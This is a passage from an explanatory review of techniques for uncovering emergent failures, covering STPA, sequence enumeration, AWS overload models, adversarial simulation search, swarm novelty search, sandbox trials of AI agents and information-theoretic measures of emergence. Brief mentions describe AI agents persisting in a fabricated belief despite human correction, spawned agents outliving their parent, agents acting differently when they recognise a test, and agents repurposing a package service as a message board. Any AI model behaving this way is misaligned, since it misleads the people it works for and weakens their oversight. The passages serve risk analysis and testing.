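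STPA has alternatives. Kaloudi and Li's *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems* compares four methods using a drone swarm under attack. In the scenario, an attacker feeds false data into some sensors. The affected drones misjudge their own state and send wrong commands to their motors. Because the drones cooperate, one drone's error also enters the others' estimates. Kaloudi and Li chose seven conditions that make emergent harm more likely, such as feedback that amplifies a disturbance, and judged how well each method dealt with them.

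Of the four methods, only STPA-SafeSec, a version of STPA that adds security, dealt well with interactions between components, feedback loops and systems that change over time. FMVEA examines how each component could fail or be misused on its own, so it does not account for interactions. Bayesian networks and a framework built on event and attack trees can assign probabilities to unknowns, which STPA-SafeSec cannot do. STPA-SafeSec also did not adequately cover the attacker's point of view, and it left out components that may conceal information, such as controllers based on neural networks. Kaloudi and Li suggest using the methods together.

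They based these ratings on what others had written about each method. They did not run the four analyses on the same swarm and count the hazards each one found, but left that for later work. The comparison is therefore a reasoned opinion about what the methods are designed to detect. It fits the drone example above, where every unsafe combination involved two or more components that were all working, so a list of single failures would have included none of them.

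### Hazards among AI agents

For AI agents, an analyst can start from an existing list. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists conditions that make group failures more likely and matches each with the failures it tends to produce. If agents pass work to one another in free-form text, misunderstandings are likely. If they share an underlying model, they are likely to make the same mistakes and then take their agreement as confirmation. If they can start other agents, some of those may keep running after the agent that started them has stopped.

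In one illustration, a company chatbot asks a booking agent for a flight to Sydney. The contractor who wants the trip didn't specify a departure airport or ticket class, so the chatbot's written request omits them too. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive at head office, as most travellers are, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. If the request were a form with a field for each detail, the booking agent would find two fields empty and ask for the missing information. An analyst who lists "request a flight" as a control action and asks what feedback the booking agent has would see the problem before anybody travelled.

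Shared files need the same scrutiny as messages. Reid and colleagues describe an incident from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies work in one digital environment. In 2025 an agent running on OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked another agent to look the list up, and that agent created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. Asking STPA's second question about the action "create a shared file" leads fairly directly to this hazard. As one remedy, Reid and colleagues propose recording who created each file and on what evidence. They note that this group already included models from different companies, which was not enough to prevent the problem.

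Analysts can also easily draw the system's boundary in the wrong place. A company analysing its customer-service agent may assume that the agent will deal only with people. Once some customers send their own agents, that analysis no longer describes the system, which now contains components the company did not choose and cannot inspect.

The deeper difficulty is that STPA starts from a list of control actions, which a capable agent may not have. Reid and colleagues observe that risk assessors are asked to approve systems whose possible activities nobody could list in full, and that many projects never get past the experimental stage for this reason. The usual solution is to cut the agent's permissions until a list becomes possible, but this also removes much of what made the agent useful. Reid and colleagues mention that people could instead approve each plan rather than the agent as a whole,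 or that an agent could earn wider permissions over time, as an apprentice does. Either approach could suit a single agent whose work people have time to read. But an approver who sees one plan at a time can miss harmful interactions between plans, just as someone watching only one of the twelve drones turn for home would see nothing wrong.

### Generating every short sequence of events

Some harmful combinations depend on the exact order of events. People are bad at imagining every possible order, but a computer can list them. The faulty step in the AWS outage of October 2025 is small enough to use as an example. It involves two Enactors, a slow one with an old plan and a fast one with a new plan. Each checks that its plan is newer than the one in use and then writes it. The fast one finishes by deleting old plans, including the slow one's.

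If the slow Enactor checks after the fast one has written, the check fails and it stops. Counting those cases, the events can happen in nine different orders:

| When the slow Enactor checks | When it writes | Orders | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fast one writes | Before the fast one writes | 3 | The new plan is in use |
| Before the fast one writes | Between the fast one's write and its clean-up | 2 | The clean-up deletes the plan in use, and the record is empty |
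| Before the fast one writes | After the clean-up | 2 | An out-of-date plan is in use |
| After the fast one writes | Never | 2 | The new plan is in use |

Two of the nine orders produce the outage. Two more leave an out-of-date plan in use, a different fault with the same cause. Anybody who read through the list would notice both faults. In normal operation, though, the slow Enactor takes so little time between its check and its write that almost every run follows one of the harmless orders, so years of good service are little evidence that the system is free of these faults.

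Monterey Phoenix, a modelling language from the US Naval Postgraduate School, automates the listing of possible interactions. The analyst describes each component separately, as a set of events and the orders in which they can occur, and then adds the rules that connect the components. The tool generates every combined sequence within a chosen limit, called the *scope*, on how often any event may repeat. Kristin Giammarco, a systems engineer at the school, has used it to look for unwanted emergent behaviour. People read the generated sequences and pick out those that nobody intended. This method has an advantage over a model checker because people can recognise a bad outcome when they see it, without the analyst having to specify it in advance.

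The limit has to be low because the number of sequences grows extremely fast. Three components that each go through three events in a fixed order can interleave them in 1,680 ways. Five such components can do so in about 168 million ways, too many for anyone to read and hard even for a program to sort. Users of such tools rely on what the computer scientist Daniel Jackson called the *small scope hypothesis*, the expectation that most design errors show up in some small case.

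The record for robots gives this some support. According to Sangnier and colleagues, model checkers that worked with a known number of robots and positions found errors in published algorithms. Dixon and colleagues also found the lost-robot failure in the alpha algorithm by checking a swarm of three, before anybody had proved the cut-off, as Kouvaros and Lomuscio acknowledge. But checking only two robots would have missed this failure, and there is no general way to know that three is enough. Some behaviour appears only in larger systems. In Floyd and Jacobson's model, adding a ninth router could make a network synchronise, so a complete list of what three routers can do would have given false reassurance.

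The choice of events matters as much as the limit. If the analyst of the Enactors had treated "check and write" as one event, which is a natural way to describe the program, there would be only three possible orders, and all of them would end with the new plan in use. The model would not include the fault, which arises between the check and the write. To find it, the analyst must already suspect that something could happen between those two steps.

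### Models that predict when a service gets stuck

A list of sequences is of little use for predicting overload, because the harm comes from thousands of requests arriving too fast rather than from any single order of events. A coarse description of the quantities involved may be enough. Isaacs and colleagues, most of them at AWS, set out to predict which services are prone to metastable failure, in which retries and similar feedback sustain an overload after its cause has passed. They use a chain of models, each slower and more realistic than the one before.

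| Model | What it represents | Time for an analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Queueing model | Average movement between states of the queue | Seconds |
| Simulator | Every request, timer and retry, one event at a time | Minutes |
| Emulator | A dummy service on real cloud machines | Hours |
| Stress test | The actual service | Hours or more |

The worked example is a server that can answer 10 requests a second and normally receives 5. A client gives up on a request after five seconds and retries up to five times. The server's queue holds at most 150 requests. Under its normal load, nothing about the server looks dangerous.

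The queueing model reduces the service to two numbers, the length of the queue and the number of requests waiting to be retried. For every pair of values, it gives the most likely next change. Isaacs and colleagues draw these changes as arrows on a map. Where both numbers are small, the arrows lead back to an empty queue. When the queue is longer than about 40 and at least 30 requests are waiting to be retried, the arrows lead towards a long queue and ever more retries, and the service is likely to stay in that state.

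A rough calculation gives a similar result. If the server handles 10 requests a second, a request that joins behind 50 others waits the full five seconds, and the client gives up before the answer comes. With five retries for every failed request, the load can rise from 5 requests a second to 30, three times what the server can handle.

The same arithmetic suggests making the queue shorter. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to work through, so the server spends its time on requests that clients have abandoned. If the queue holds only 35, no request waits longer than about three and a half seconds. The server turns many requests away during a surge but answers the rest on time. The same approach let the database recover in the earlier retry example.

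Isaacs and colleagues tested both versions in the simulator. Each received its normal 5 requests a second for five minutes, then 15 a second for ten minutes, and then 5 again for half an hour. The queueing model had predicted that the server with the short queue should recover and that the one with the long queue was unlikely to. The short-queue server did recover, while the long-queue server was still stuck half an hour after the surge.

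The emulator then ran the long-queue version on AWS's own infrastructure, using a dummy service that sleeps instead of doing work, and it also got stuck. But retries made up a share of the traffic 20% higher than in the simulator, and Isaacs and colleagues had not yet found out why. They expect some disagreement between each stage and the next. The queueing model, for instance, replaces individual timers with average rates, and its figures become less accurate as retries increase, which is when an operator most needs them. They use it to find the dangerous region quickly and rely on the slower models for exact numbers. They think none of the models has much practical value until a test on the real service confirms the result.

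This method requires the analyst to suspect the loop already. If the model above had left out retries, it would have predicted a full recovery every time, because a server that can answer 10 requests a second can handle 5. Isaacs and colleagues found that a small set of parts (queues, time-outs, worker threads and retry rules) was enough to describe several AWS services, and they have linked models of up to three interdependent services. Somebody still has to recognise those parts in a program that may not look like a queue. In the EC2 failure of October 2025, five months after they presented this work, the "requests" were attempts to renew leases on physical machines, and the surge came from the recovery of another service, DynamoDB. A model of the lease manager might well have shown the danger if its author had thought to include several hours without DynamoDB.

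The published evidence is one small example in which the models broadly agree with one another. Isaacs and colleagues say they already use the method to advise AWS teams on which settings to avoid, but they do not report how many dangerous settings it has found in real services or how many of its warnings were false. Operators can reasonably trust the models to show whether a change, such as a shorter queue or fewer retries, will make a service more or less likely to fail, but have less reason to trust their estimates of the exact load at which it will fail.

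Robot engineers face the same gap between models. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* (2024) tested a swarm in a coarse simulator, in a detailed one and with real robots, and measured how likely a robot was to enter zones marked red or amber in a fire-exit scenario. The probabilities differed between the two simulators and changed again with the real robots. The researchers had expected this, because the simulators handled random movement and collision avoidance, among other things, differently. Although the coarse simulator was a poor guide to how often something would happen, it was useful for finding possible problems. Its robots avoided one another more often than they did their jobs, which could lead to *livelock*, where all the robots keep moving out of the way and none makes progress.

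## Searching simulations for unexpected behaviour

A simulation can reveal a problem that nobody anticipated, but only if someone runs it under conditions that trigger the problem. There are usually far too many combinations of conditions to try them all. Twelve settings with two values each give 4,096 combinations, and with five values each they give about 244 million. A tester limited to a few hundred runs can spread them evenly over the *operating envelope* (the range of conditions in which the system is meant to work), steer them towards failure, or steer them towards behaviour unlike any seen so far.

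Spreading simulation runs evenly across the possible conditions works well for finding problems that affect a large share of them. If a share *f* of all conditions causes a problem, *n* runs under randomly chosen conditions will find at least one case with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. A hundred runs have a 63% chance of finding a problem that affects 1% of conditions, but only a 0.01% chance of finding one that affects one condition in a million.

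### Sixteen runs for twelve settings

Haugen and colleagues spread their runs evenly across twelve settings when they tested Kongsberg's simulated uncrewed rescue vessel. The vessel responds to a distress call, and a run fails if the rescue vessel does not detect the vessel that sent the call. Six settings describe the situation at sea: wind, waves, visibility, and the other vessel's heading, speed and distance from its reported position. The rest include the camera's resolution and angle.

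In the first round, each setting had a low and a high value. The team ran 16 of the 4,096 possible combinations, chosen so that each setting was low in eight runs and high in the other eight. Comparing the two groups of eight gave an estimate of each setting's effect. Six settings seemed to matter. A statistical model built from the effects of individual settings explained 93% of the variation in the results, which Haugen and colleagues took as a sign that the estimates were trustworthy.

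That figure is weaker evidence than it sounds. Twelve effects fitted to 16 results would explain about 80% of the variation on average even if the results were random. Distance also dominated the results. The team had set its high value at 5 km, beyond the envelope's limit of 4 km, to check that the method would catch a known weakness. The method did catch it, but all eight runs at 5 km failed, so the only evidence about the other eleven settings came from the eight runs at 0 km, of which six succeeded and two failed.

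With only two failures, a setting seems to matter if both happened at the same value, and seems irrelevant if one happened at each of its two values. The reported success rates imply that distance accounts for 60% of the variation, and that each setting with both failures at the same value accounts for just under 7%. Distance and five of these settings therefore account for the reported 93%. The list of six could have been different if a different pair of runs had failed.

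Emergent failures are likely to depend on combinations of settings, which are harder to test. Twelve settings have 12 single effects and 66 pairwise ones, but 16 runs allow only 15 independent comparisons, so each comparison mixes several effects. Haugen and colleagues accepted this because they wanted single effects at this stage and expected interactions among three or more settings to be insignificant.

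In the second round, Haugen and colleagues gave the six sea conditions five values each and tried 25 of the 15,625 combinations with each camera resolution. The low-resolution camera failed in one run and the high-resolution camera failed in seven. According to them, a tester who started from the easiest conditions and changed one setting at a time would have found none of the failures. They did not set out to explain why the high-resolution camera did worse.

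A later group of eight runs with the high-resolution camera shows how the effects of different conditions become hard to separate. The runs varied six conditions, but three are enough to show the problem. Each row of the table covers two runs that had the same result.

| Wind | Waves | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | None | 2.75 km | Found |
| 8 m/s | 3 m | 3.55 km | Missed |
| 12 m/s | None | 3.55 km | Missed |
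| 12 m/s | 3 m | 2.75 km | Missed |

Three simple explanations fit every result. The first is that the camera misses the vessel whenever there is strong wind or any waves, regardless of distance. The second is that strong wind or a long distance causes the miss, regardless of waves. The third is that waves or a long distance cause it, regardless of wind. Each explanation predicts that 48 of the 64 possible combinations of the six conditions would fail, since its two conditions are both harmless in only a quarter of them. Haugen and colleagues later ran all 64 and 40 failed, so none of the three explanations can be right. Their analysis of the full set found effects that involve several conditions at once.

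The eight runs did give a fair estimate of the failure rate in this area, with 75% failing against 62.5% in the full set. That may be enough for designers to decide that the system needs more work, but an operator could not use it to work out which conditions to avoid. The method took 259 tests in total, against an estimated 52,315 for full sets throughout. Haugen and colleagues recommend it for systems that are not safety-critical, when resources are limited. They also count any failure that is not intuitive as emergent, so an ordinary limit of the camera could qualify.

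### A failure region a few metres wide

The low-resolution camera failed once in eight runs around a point that experts considered risky. The failure occurred with wind at 14 m/s, waves of 6 m, a distance of 1.8 km, a heading of 90 degrees, a speed of 8 m/s and visibility of 18 km. Wind, waves, distance and visibility were each at the milder of the two values used in those runs, so bad weather doesn't obviously explain the failure.

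To find how far the failure extended, the team centred eight new runs on the failing point, with every condition moved up or down by 10% of its range. All eight succeeded. They halved the step to 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. At 0.16% every run still succeeded, and at 0.08% every run failed. A step of 0.08% changes the distance by about three metres and the waves by less than a centimetre.

Haugen and colleagues conclude that the probability of failure in the area they investigated is between 0.8% and 1.6%. These figures are ratios of lengths, 0.08 and 0.16 divided by 10. They would be correct if the failure region were narrow in one direction and as wide as the whole area in the other five. If the region is a box that is equally narrow in all six directions, its share of the volume is the sixth power of the ratio. Halving 10% six times gives 0.16%, so the box is at most 1/64 as wide as the area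 and fills at most 1/64⁶ of the volume, or about one part in 69 billion.

Eight runs would have had at best one chance in nine billion of hitting such a box, so another explanation is more likely. There might be many small failure regions, but they would need to fill about 8% of the space for eight runs to have an even chance of hitting one, and the 56 successful runs around the failing point would then be quite a coincidence. A thin sheet is more plausible. So is a simulator fault that occurs only at exact values, since the heading and visibility were both exactly at the limits of their ranges. Heading alone cannot be the cause, because three other runs at 90 degrees succeeded. Haugen and colleagues got the same results when they repeated their runs, but a simulator fault could be just as repeatable.

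Twelve more runs would help to decide. Starting from the failing point each time, a tester could move each of the six conditions up and then down by 10% of its range, holding the other five fixed. If the failure persists after most of these changes, the region is a sheet and affects far more of the envelope than a box would. If every change removes the failure, the next step is to rerun the point with a different time step or another simulator. Haugen and colleagues recommend no changes for the low-resolution camera, which seems premature because the camera failed in two of 33 widely spaced runs and nobody has explained this failure.

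### Learning how to cause a collision

An evenly spread search ignores what it has already found until a person plans the next round. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, describe a search that learns from every run how to make the next one worse. A program chooses the disturbances in a simulation, such as the moment when a pilot turns, and collects a score:

- At every step, it gets the logarithm of the chosen disturbance's probability, so unlikely disturbances cost more.
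- If the run ends in a failure, it gets a fixed reward.
- If the run ends safely, it loses points according to how far the run was from failing.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the most likely of the failing runs gets the highest score. Ten mildly unusual turns with a probability of one half each have a joint probability of about one in 1,000, so they score higher than a single violent swerve with a probability of one in 100,000. The penalty for distance guides the search before it has found any failure, because a near miss loses fewer points than a wide one. The program only needs to control the simulator's random numbers, which also lets it replay any run exactly, and it can work without access to the internals of the system under test.

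Lee and colleagues tried this on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft come too close. They counted it as a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Of 100 searches with three aircraft, 25 ended in a failure, and several of these came from the way the aircraft coordinate. ACAS X uses messages between pairs of aircraft to decide which one climbs and which descends. An aircraft that gets conflicting messages from the other two normally stays level while they go around it. In these coordination failures, all three aircraft got conflicting messages, followed the same vertical rate and kept closing in.

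This is a clear example of emergent behaviour. The messages are meant to keep any two aircraft from manoeuvring in the same vertical direction, but three pairwise agreements can contradict one another, so no test with two aircraft could have exposed the problem. The developers already knew of it, so the result confirmed that the search could find a real weakness without prior information about it.

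In encounters between two aircraft, the steered search found more failures as its computing time increased, while random sampling found none in the same time. Lee and colleagues started the three aircraft on courses that would cross, so the result of 25 in 100 is not an accident rate. A search that finds no failure is also inconclusive, because it may have missed one.

A variant runs two systems side by side and looks for encounters in which only one of them fails. In 27,000 recorded paths in each direction, it found 28 in which only ACAS X failed and 39 in which only its predecessor failed. This comparison could be useful before any update, because a new version that is safer overall can still be worse in particular situations. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extends the method to cars and reports that deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to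 choose the disturbances, finds likelier failures than the original search and is more efficient.

### An alarm that came too late

Adaptive stress testing finds a likely way for a system to fail, but does not estimate the total risk of failure. For air traffic, Blom, Everdij and Bouarfa (2016), in *Emergent Behaviour*, estimate about one mid-air collision per billion flight hours, while controllers and pilots take 10 to 100 actions per hour. Ordinary random simulations would take a lifetime to produce enough collisions to estimate that risk.

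One solution is to divide the path to a collision into stages. Suppose a collision happens in one in ten billion runs, and five stages lead to it, each with a one in 100 chance of following from the one before. A few thousand runs are enough to estimate the probability of reaching the first stage. The simulator then copies the runs that reached it, continues them with new random numbers, and estimates the probability of the second stage in the same way. Multiplying the five estimates gives the probability of a collision. The method needs a simulator whose present state contains everything that affects the future, or the estimate will be biased.

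Blom and colleagues describe a proposal to let aircraft frequently cross a runway used for departures, with an alarm to warn the air traffic controller if a crossing and a take-off coincided. Early assessments used event trees, diagrams that start from one event and branch according to whether each safeguard works. They predicted that the alarm would reduce the risk significantly. But in simulations of the pilots, controller, aircraft and alarm together, the alarm made little difference.

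In most runs where the alarm could have helped, a pilot had already seen the other aircraft and begun to react. When neither pilot had noticed in time, the alarm often failed too, because it sounded late, the radio message took time, or someone reacted slowly or wrongly. To use invented numbers, if pilots miss one conflict in ten and the alarm works nine times in ten, an event tree that treats the two failures as independent gives 1% of conflicts unresolved. But if the alarm resolves only one in ten of the conflicts that pilots miss, 9% remain unresolved, compared with 10% without any alarm.

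An analyst who knew the second figure could have put it in the event tree and got the same answer, but the simulation calculated that figure from the timing of each person's and machine's actions. Stroeve, Blom and Bakker (2013), in *Contrasting safety assessments of a runway incursion scenario*, compared the two methods in detail and concluded that the risk could not be inferred from the performance of individual people and systems. Both results, however, came from models rather than counts of real collisions.

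Blom and colleagues therefore list the differences between a simulation and reality, estimate the size of each, and test how strongly it affects the calculated risk. What the model includes can matter as much as its numbers. Their largest category, 41% of known hazards, involves unnoticed differences in the information that people and machines are using. If a pilot mishears 31,000 feet as 32,000, the controller and the aircraft's computer will both work correctly, but from different altitudes. A simulation in which everybody always knows the true altitude cannot produce this hazard, however many times it is run.

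The same approach can test wanted behaviour. In one proposal, pilots would keep their own distance from other aircraft, using one system to share long-term flight plans and another to resolve conflicts at short notice. In simulations with three times the traffic of a busy day in 2005, very few aircraft came much closer than the required five nautical miles. Blom and colleagues report that when the simulated planning system malfunctioned, the sharp fall in close approaches disappeared, although the short-notice system was still running. This was in effect an interaction-off test, and it showed that the safety margin depended on the two systems together.

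### Opponents that evolve

The disturbances in these searches were mostly turns and climbs. When the system under test is a team of agents, the most revealing disturbance may be another team. In *Evaluating Different Genetic Operators in the Testing for Unwanted Emergent Behavior*, Denzinger and Kidney (2006) bred groups of "attack agents" to make the tested agents misbehave. The tested agents were student programs that controlled robots digging survivors out of the rubble in a simulated city after an earthquake. Some survivors could be dug out only by two or more robots working together.

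In *Testing the limits of emergent behavior in MAS*, Kidney and Denzinger have each attack agent follow a fixed list of 50 actions. The program starts with seven pairs of lists, runs each pair in the simulator alongside two tested agents, and scores the pair by how few survivors the tested agents rescue. It then combines and alters the better lists, replaces the worst ones, and repeats this for ten generations, which takes about five hours.

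In one small world, the tested agents scored six points when they worked alone and two against the evolved opponents. In another, their score fell from eight to one. The recordings were more useful than these scores, which could be expected to fall against opponents trying to lower them. When an attack agent came near, the tested agents sometimes stopped digging for survivors they could have rescued alone. After a while they stopped doing anything, although they had energy and time left.

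The program searched only for low scores, and people discovered the paralysis by watching the runs it had picked out. A rough measure of harm can therefore be enough to find an unexpected fault, if somebody looks at the worst cases. The opponents could neither plan nor communicate, so the method does not need testers as sophisticated as the system they test. The evidence comes from only one student team's system, which probably had more faults than a commercial product would.

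### Rewarding whatever is new

*Novelty search* rewards each run for being different from earlier runs, so unlike a search that steers towards failure, it doesn't need a definition of failure. Brown, Turner and colleagues (2016) used it in *Discovery and Exploration of Novel Swarm Behaviors given Limited Robot Capabilities* to explore what a swarm of very simple robots could do. Each robot has two wheels, a one-bit sensor that detects whether another robot is straight ahead, and a program defined entirely by four numbers.

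The search describes each simulated swarm by five measurements, including its average speed, how spread out it is and how much it rotates. The novelty of a new behaviour *b* is its average distance from the *k* most similar behaviours in the archive:

Novelty(*b*) = (1/*k*) × [dist(*b*, β₁) + … + dist(*b*, βₖ)]

Suppose there is only one measurement, the archive contains 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, and *k* is 2. A new behaviour at 0.25 scores 0.05, because its two nearest neighbours are each 0.05 away. One at 0.6 scores 0.3, so the search is more likely to breed from it. As the archive fills with similar behaviours, the same behaviour scores lower, and the search moves on to different ones.

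Brown and colleagues used 30 robots, 15 neighbours and 100 generations, and collected 8,020 behaviours. A program sorted these into groups, and the team looked at one typical case from each. Two of the patterns, circling in an evenly spaced ring and gathering in a cluster, were already known for such robots. Three were new, and nobody had asked for them: dispersing, following walls, and milling around one another as ants and fish do.

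The measurements determine what counts as new. A swarm standing still in a ring would score almost the same on all five of Brown and colleagues' measurements as one standing still in two tight groups on opposite sides of the same circle. A search that had found the ring would therefore treat the split swarm as barely new, though a swarm that has divided in two might be the most important thing for an operator to find. Measurements can also be too broad. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013) reports that the search wastes considerable effort when the measurements are unrelated to the task, and studies ways to combine novelty with a score for success.

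Later work tries to avoid choosing the measurements by hand. *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors* (2023) adapts the search to the preferences of a person who doesn't need to know beforehand which behaviours are possible. Mattson, Raveendra and colleagues (2025), in *Discovery and Deployment of Emergent Robot Swarm Behaviors via Representation Learning*, trained a neural network on videos of simulated swarms. The network learned to place two cropped and rotated versions of the same video close together, and other videos further away. The learned representation reflected the range of behaviours more accurately than the hand-made measurements did. No method is certain to find every behaviour, though. *Exploring Behavior Discovery Methods for Heterogeneous Swarms of Limited-Capability Robots* (2023) compared novelty search with random search in swarms of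 mixed robots, using several kinds of measurement, and some combinations of search and measurement missed certain behaviours.

Mattson and colleagues also tested whether the behaviours they found worked outside the simulator. They measured real robots costing about $80 each, adjusted the simulator to match, and ran the resulting programs on eight of them. Gathering, circling and dispersal all worked. Behaviours found without adjusting the simulator were much less likely to work. A search rewards anything unusual, so it tends to find flaws in the simulated physics, as the seekers did in OpenAI's hide-and-seek when they rode on boxes.

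To keep the search from exploiting such flaws, Mattson and colleagues made the simulated robots less capable than the real ones. This suits a designer who wants behaviour that works reliably, but it is less suitable for someone looking for danger. A real robot might slip past an obstacle that always stops the simulated one, and the search would miss any harm that followed. A safety tester could run the simulation both with and without the reduced capabilities, then use real robots to check any behaviour that appears in only one version.

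### Trials of AI agents in a sandbox

Groups of AI agents have no short set of rules to simulate, so testers usually run the agents themselves in a *sandbox*, a closed environment with invented users, files and money. *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide* (Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) collects ways to make these trials more demanding. Testers can delay or corrupt messages between agents and check whether the others notice and recover. They can also give some agents false or harmful content to spread, then measure how far it spreads as they vary which agents are connected. The guide includes no trials of its own, so it provides little evidence of how many problems these tests would find.

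Running time limits the kind of search that is possible. Lee and colleagues simulated each three-aircraft encounter 1,000 times. Anthropic's test of three agents with incompatible tasks took four hours per run, so 1,000 runs would take 4,000 hours of running time for each starting situation. A language model may also answer the same message differently the second time, so a search that depends on returning to an earlier moment may be unable to reproduce it.

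With so few runs, it may be better to vary fewer things and try every combination. Five yes-or-no choices, such as whether the agents can write to a shared file and whether their tasks are possible, make 32 combinations. Running each combination four times takes 128 runs, about as many as Anthropic did with every model in that test. Unlike 16 runs for twelve settings, this design can distinguish the effect of two causes together from the effect of each alone. The attack on Hugging Face involved both a shared message board and impossible exercises, and someone running a trial that never varied them independently could have blamed either one.

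A sandbox also has to resemble the deployed system. A trial should use the same instructions and software, because OpenAI found that changing these can greatly change an agent's behaviour. It should also use the same number of agents, as Anthropic's programming groups showed. If language models play the customers, they may share the habits of the agents under test and be easier to deal with than real people. An agent that recognises a test may also behave differently in it.

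Making a sandbox safer can make it less realistic. Removing a connection prevents agents from doing harm through it, but also prevents testers from discovering problems that depend on it. If OpenAI's testers had replaced the package service with a fixed folder of downloads, the agents could not have used it as a message board, and the testers would not have learned from the trial that they might.

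## Measuring whether a pattern belongs to the group or to its parts

People watching a long recording of a thirty-agent trial can imagine patterns or miss real ones. Several researchers have tried to replace this judgement with a numerical measure. Every such measure requires choosing which observable to record and what to count as the sum of the parts.

Suppose two robots patrol a corridor of four cells. They start at opposite ends, and each turns round when it reaches an end. They meet in the middle and stop, each waiting for the other to move. Let the sum of the parts be every combination of what each robot does alone in the corridor. An investigator who records only positions will find nothing new in the jam, because each robot also passes through the middle cells when alone. Recording speed as well shows that the jam is new, because neither robot ever stops when alone.

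### Order as a fall in entropy

The simplest kind of measure treats emergence as a gain in order. Entropy is the uncertainty about where a randomly chosen robot is:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of robots in cell *i*. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If robots are spread evenly over eight cells, H is 3 bits, and three yes-or-no questions are enough to find any one of them. If they gather in two cells, half in each, H is 1 bit.

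*Quantitative Emergence* (Mnif and Müller-Schloer, 2011) builds on this idea. Its method, as described in *Formalization of Weak Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (Szabo and Teo, 2015), subtracts the entropy at the end of a run from the entropy at the beginning and counts a positive difference as emergence. For the gathering robots, the difference is 2 bits.

Robots that gather in two places produce the same 2-bit fall in entropy whether engineers planned the gathering or the robots have jammed in two doorways. Entropy would also fall by 2 bits if each robot had its own instruction to drive to one of two charging stations and ignored the other robots. The formula includes no baseline for robots acting independently, so the investigator has to supply one, for example by repeating the run with the robots unable to sense one another. If the entropy still falls by 2 bits, the order does not come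 from interaction.

The gain also depends on the size of the cells. Suppose the eight cells form a row, and the investigator merges neighbours to make four larger cells. The even spread now has 2 bits of entropy. Robots that gather in the old cells 1 and 2 all fall in one large cell, so the gain is still 2 bits. If they gather in the old cells 2 and 3, they are just as close together, but they occupy two large cells and the gain is only 1 bit.

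Szabo and Teo point out that the measure handles only one attribute at a time. If a flock is spread across a field but flying in one direction, the measure shows a large gain in order for headings but none for positions, so someone who records only positions would miss the pattern. Other researchers have extended the approach to several continuous attributes at once, but Szabo and Teo report that this takes heavy computation and a lot of user intervention.

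### What the group tells about its own future

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Reconciling emergences*, ask instead whether the group as a whole predicts its future better than its parts do separately. They use *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B:

I(A; B) = H(B) − H(B | A)

Here H(B | A) is the uncertainty about B that remains once A is known. If B is a fair coin and A always matches it, A carries 1 bit of information about B. If A matches it 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so A carries 0.53 bits.

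The investigator chooses a group variable *V*, such as the centre of a flock, and records the state *X*ʲ of each part *j*. The score is

Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σⱼ I(Xʲₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

In words, it is what the group variable tells about its own next value, minus the sum of what each part tells about it.

One of their examples uses *parity*, which is whether a number is even or odd. Three lamps start in a random pattern and switch to another random pattern at every step, but the parity of the number of lit lamps stays the same. Somebody who can see only one lamp learns nothing about the next parity, because the other two are as likely to make the total even as odd. Over many runs, each lamp therefore provides 0 bits of information about the next parity and the current parity provides 1 bit, so Ψ is 1. If the lamps keep their parity only 90% of the time, Ψ is 0.53.

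A positive score is sufficient for what Rosas and colleagues call causal emergence. The sum counts each part's information about the next value of *V* at least once. If the group variable contains more information about that value than the sum, some of that information cannot be in any single part.

Emergence does not require a positive score, because the sum can count the same information many times. Suppose the three lamps also share a colour, red or green, which is chosen at random for each run and never changes during it. If *V* is the parity and the colour together, it gives 2 bits of information about its next value, and each lamp gives 1 bit, the colour. Ψ is then 2 − 3 = −1, although the parity behaves exactly as before.

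Rosas and colleagues tested the score on ten simulated birds following Reynolds's flocking rules, with the centre of the flock as the group variable. The score was positive when the birds avoided one another moderately. It was negative when they did not avoid one another at all and circled in a tight group, a result the researchers called inconclusive. In the Game of Life, the researchers let pairs of moving patterns collide, used the types of pattern on the grid as the group variable, and found a score of 0.58.

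Sas, Rosas and colleagues (2026), in *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems*, correct for the double-counting. When all *n* parts share some information, the sum subtracts it *n* times instead of once, so their simplest correction adds it back *n* − 1 times. For the coloured lamps this gives −1 + 2 = 1, which is the parity again. The correction raised the average score of the tightly circling birds from −1.39 to 0.66. In recordings of a school of ten real fish, it raised the score from −0.01 to 0.98.

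The correction can also make the score too high. Sas and colleagues take the shared information to be the smallest amount that any one part provides. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes this amount as an upper bound. Suppose each lamp has its own random colour, unrelated to the others, and *V* is the list of all three. *V* provides 3 bits and each lamp provides 1, so Ψ is correctly 0. But because each lamp provides the same amount, the formula treats the three different bits as one shared bit and raises the score to 2. The result for the fish would be more convincing if it were compared with the score for an artificial school, assembled from the tracks of fish in separate recordings, which could not have influenced one another.

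### High scores without interaction

Even the uncorrected score can be positive when the parts have no effect on one another. Suppose two lamps are each set on or off at random and then left alone, and *V* is whether they match. Neither lamp alone gives any information about *V*, but *V* predicts its own future value perfectly, so Ψ is 1. This result is correct under the definition used by Rosas and colleagues, which concerns prediction. But the pattern fails the interaction-off test because the lamps have no connection to cut.

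The score can also fail to detect a pattern that comes from interaction. When all the routers in Floyd and Jacobson's network send their messages together, knowing one router's timing is enough to know the group's. Ten routers in perfect step would have a negative score, and the correction would raise it only to zero, even though they fell into step only because each had to handle the others' messages. Riedl and Rosas accept that such behaviour does not count as emergent. They require *synergy*, information that the parts give jointly and not separately, and they note that perfectly synchronised parts can provide only redundant information.

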